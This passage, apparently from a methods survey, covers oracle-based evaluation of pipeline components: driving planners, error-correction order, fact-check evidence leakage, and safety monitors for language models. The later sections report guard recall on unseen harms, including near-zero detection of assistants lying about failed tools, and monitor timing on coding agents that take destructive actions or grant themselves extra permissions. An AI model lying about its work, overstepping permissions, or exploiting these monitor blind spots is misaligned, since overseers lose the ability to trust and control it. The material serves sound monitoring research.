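*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the pattern of errors matters. The researchers trained a model to imitate the mistakes of three object detectors, and gave its output to a planner trained on the corresponding detector's output. With typical simulated errors, the planned path led to a collision in 3.4% to 3.6% of scenes, close to the 3.2% to 3.4% with the real detectors.

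Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for the most damaging errors that were still plausible under their model, which raised the collision rate to between 5.9% and 6.3%. These errors were no larger than the real detector's, so two detectors with the same average accuracy could differ greatly in safety. The higher rate comes from a stress test and doesn't predict how often collisions would normally occur, because the search made up to five attempts to cause one in each scene. They also didn't run the planner with true positions, so their results don't show how well it would perform with a perfect detector.

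The comparison included a simple model that drew errors from the same distribution for every object of a given type and dropped objects at a fixed rate. For one detector, the simple model's mismatch with the real position errors was about nine times the learned model's.

Newer driving benchmarks show that tests under ideal conditions have the same weakness. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), most planners seemed equally capable without noise. Noise in the car's movement lowered two planners' scores by about 10 points more when it persisted from one moment to the next than when it was independent, because small errors built up into a drift. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced simplified road users with more realistic ones, and the scores of rule-based planners fell.

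### Correcting more than one part

If an experimenter corrects several parts in turn, the order changes how important each part seems. When 1% of replies are harmful, the chat assistant's real pipeline leaves 64 errors. The table shows how many errors each correction removes.

| Order | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, then repairs | 44 (from 64 to 20) | 20 (from 20 to 0) |
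| Repairs, then detector | 14 (from 64 to 50) | 50 (from 50 to 0) |

The difference comes from six harmful replies that the detector misses and the rewriter couldn't fix even if they were detected. Correcting either part alone leaves these six in place, so their removal counts toward whichever correction is made second.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger effect in a standard tool for analysing object detectors. The tool corrected one type of error after another and kept each correction in place. It left false detections in the background until near the end, which made them seem the most important type. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of this correction and the one for misclassified objects, background errors seemed much less important.

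*TIDE* has one oracle for each of six error types and applies each separately to the original output. *TIDE* argues that this is more realistic than applying them cumulatively, because no team eliminates one type of error entirely before starting on the next. *TIVE* (2022) later applied the same method to video.

Testing corrections one at a time can miss those that help only in combination. In the image-captioning study, Nushi and colleagues found that correcting the list of activities in a picture lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language component couldn't always make a sensible sentence from the corrected words. They therefore recommend also testing corrections in combination. With a detector and an intervention, this takes only four arms: neither corrected, each corrected alone, and both corrected.

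The order would probably have mattered less for the captioning system as a whole. The gains from correcting each component separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by correcting them all together.

Nushi and colleagues also separated the image detector's two kinds of error. Removing wrong words from its list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding missing words raised it only to 58.5%. An oracle that fixes only false alarms, or only misses, can therefore show which kind of error to work on. They also proposed, but didn't try, testing "imperfect fixes", in which the system receives only some of the human corrections. This is an early version of the degraded oracle.

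Correcting a type of error doesn't always identify the component that caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE attributes to badly placed boxes come mainly from the component that classifies objects, so a team that responded by improving box placement would be working on the wrong component.

### When the true input won't exist

An oracle may supply information that no real component could obtain. Researchers often test automatic fact-checkers with evidence that is known to settle the claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examined whether such evidence would exist when a false claim first appears.

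Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks, so a search could not find one. Human fact-checkers traced the claim to a false assumption about an ingredient taken from sharks. Of 75 false claims that Glockner and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from.

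Test data can hide this problem because fact-checkers' verdicts later appear online. In MultiFC, a large dataset with evidence gathered by web search, Glockner and colleagues found signs of such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. They trained a model to predict verdicts from the claims and evidence. On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59.3 out of 100 for those with leaked evidence and 25.9 for those without. The two groups contained different claims, but a test on the same claims with and without leaked evidence also showed that the model relied on the leaks.

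The live retriever in the 2026 chemistry study often failed to find facts that existed. Better search could fix that, but it couldn't find evidence that didn't exist. Labels for AI agents can have the same flaw as leaked fact-checks, because a person who labels a finished run knows how it ended and a detector working during the run doesn't. An oracle built from such labels may flag a step that looked harmless to any observer at the time.

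### Guards and new kinds of harm

A guard is a classifier that checks a language model's conversations for harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recall a guard loses on kinds of harm absent from its training data. Existing guards were trained on too many kinds of harm for a clean test, so the researchers trained their own without examples of seven kinds. They set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

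Their main guard caught 90.8% of familiar harms but an average of only 38.8% of new ones. Its recall was 82.7% for replies that try to control the user, 46.3% for jailbreaks and zero for insecure code. It caught only 0.6% of conversations in which an assistant lied about a missing or failed software tool. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would have caught slightly more of the last two kinds of harm.

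Feng and colleagues then added two detectors for unfamiliar conversations, whether harmful or not. One measures how unlikely the text is under a language model, and the other measures how far the guard's activations lie from those on its training data. Together, they raised average recall only to 45.7%. They also flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none.

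In the chat assistant example, these errors could cancel the gain. If all 100 harmful replies were of new kinds, the extra recall would repair five or six more of them. But if 1% of the harmless requests were in an unfamiliar language, the extra false alarms would spoil about 10 replies.

Adding a few examples of a new kind of harmless case to the detector's reference data partly fixes the problem. With only the activation-based detector added, including 20 harmless Swahili conversations cut the false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while recall stayed at 44.8%. But a team can do this only after it has noticed the new kind of case. Training the guard on more kinds of harm helped with some unseen kinds, such as scheming, but not reliably with others.

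Recall can fall to 38.8% when a harm is new, and a team can use a drop of this size in its simulation. This figure is not an estimate of commercial guards' recall, because they train on more varied data.

### Flags at the wrong time

A correct flag is of little use if it comes after the damage. Felicia and colleagues measured timing in 108 runs where a coding agent began a violation at a known step. They counted a flag as timely if it came at that step or within the next three. Their main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of detected runs with a timely flag. The last column of the table multiplies this rate by recall.

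| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Timely share of detected runs | Timely share of all bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| Rules, with uncertain steps passed to GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |
| 23 behavioural constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 2% |

A simulation that used the pattern rules' recall of 86.1% would greatly overstate the benefit of an intervention that needs timely flags. The rules' flags were timed no better than flags placed at a random step in every run, 24% of which would be timely.

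The pattern rules mostly fired too early, by an average of five steps, although the paper describes this as a problem of late detection. They matched ordinary code before the agent had done anything wrong. The usefulness of an early flag depends on the intervention. Shutting the agent down would still prevent the violation, but the same rules would also shut down 78% of the clean runs. A single warning would be wasted because the agent would have nothing to correct yet.

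The simulation should use the full range of delays rather than their average. The GPT-4.1-mini detector fired 0.4 steps early on average because a few flags came very early, but 93% came at or after the start of the violation. Timing also varied by type of violation, with timely flags in every detected case of destructive action but in only 72% of detected cases where the agent gave itself extra permissions. There were only about 18 runs of each type. Language models wrote all of them, so the timing of violations by real agents may be harder to detect.

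The alarm threshold also affects timing, since lowering it leads to earlier flags but more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues) sets the threshold on calibration data to keep the risk within a chosen limit. This simple method was competitive with more elaborate statistical tests on maths reasoning and red-teaming data. The limit normally holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data, so it offers little protection against the new kinds of harm in the previous experiment.

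### What to report

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge what an oracle result implies for a real pipeline. The table gives them for the chat assistant, with a harmful reply and a spoiled one treated as equally bad.

| What to state | Chat assistant, per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| What the oracle knew | whether each reply was harmful, but not which passage or how to fix it |
| The ceiling | 20 errors if 1% of replies are harmful (100 without the pipeline); 2 errors if 0.1% are (10 without it) |
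| The learned detector's result | 64 errors at 1%; 24 errors at 0.1% |
| The break-even line | recall must exceed 12.4 times the false-positive rate at 1%, and 125 times at 0.1%; the detector achieves 35 times |
| Errors left out of the simulation | misses concentrated in the most harmful replies, new kinds of harm, harmless requests in unfamiliar languages |
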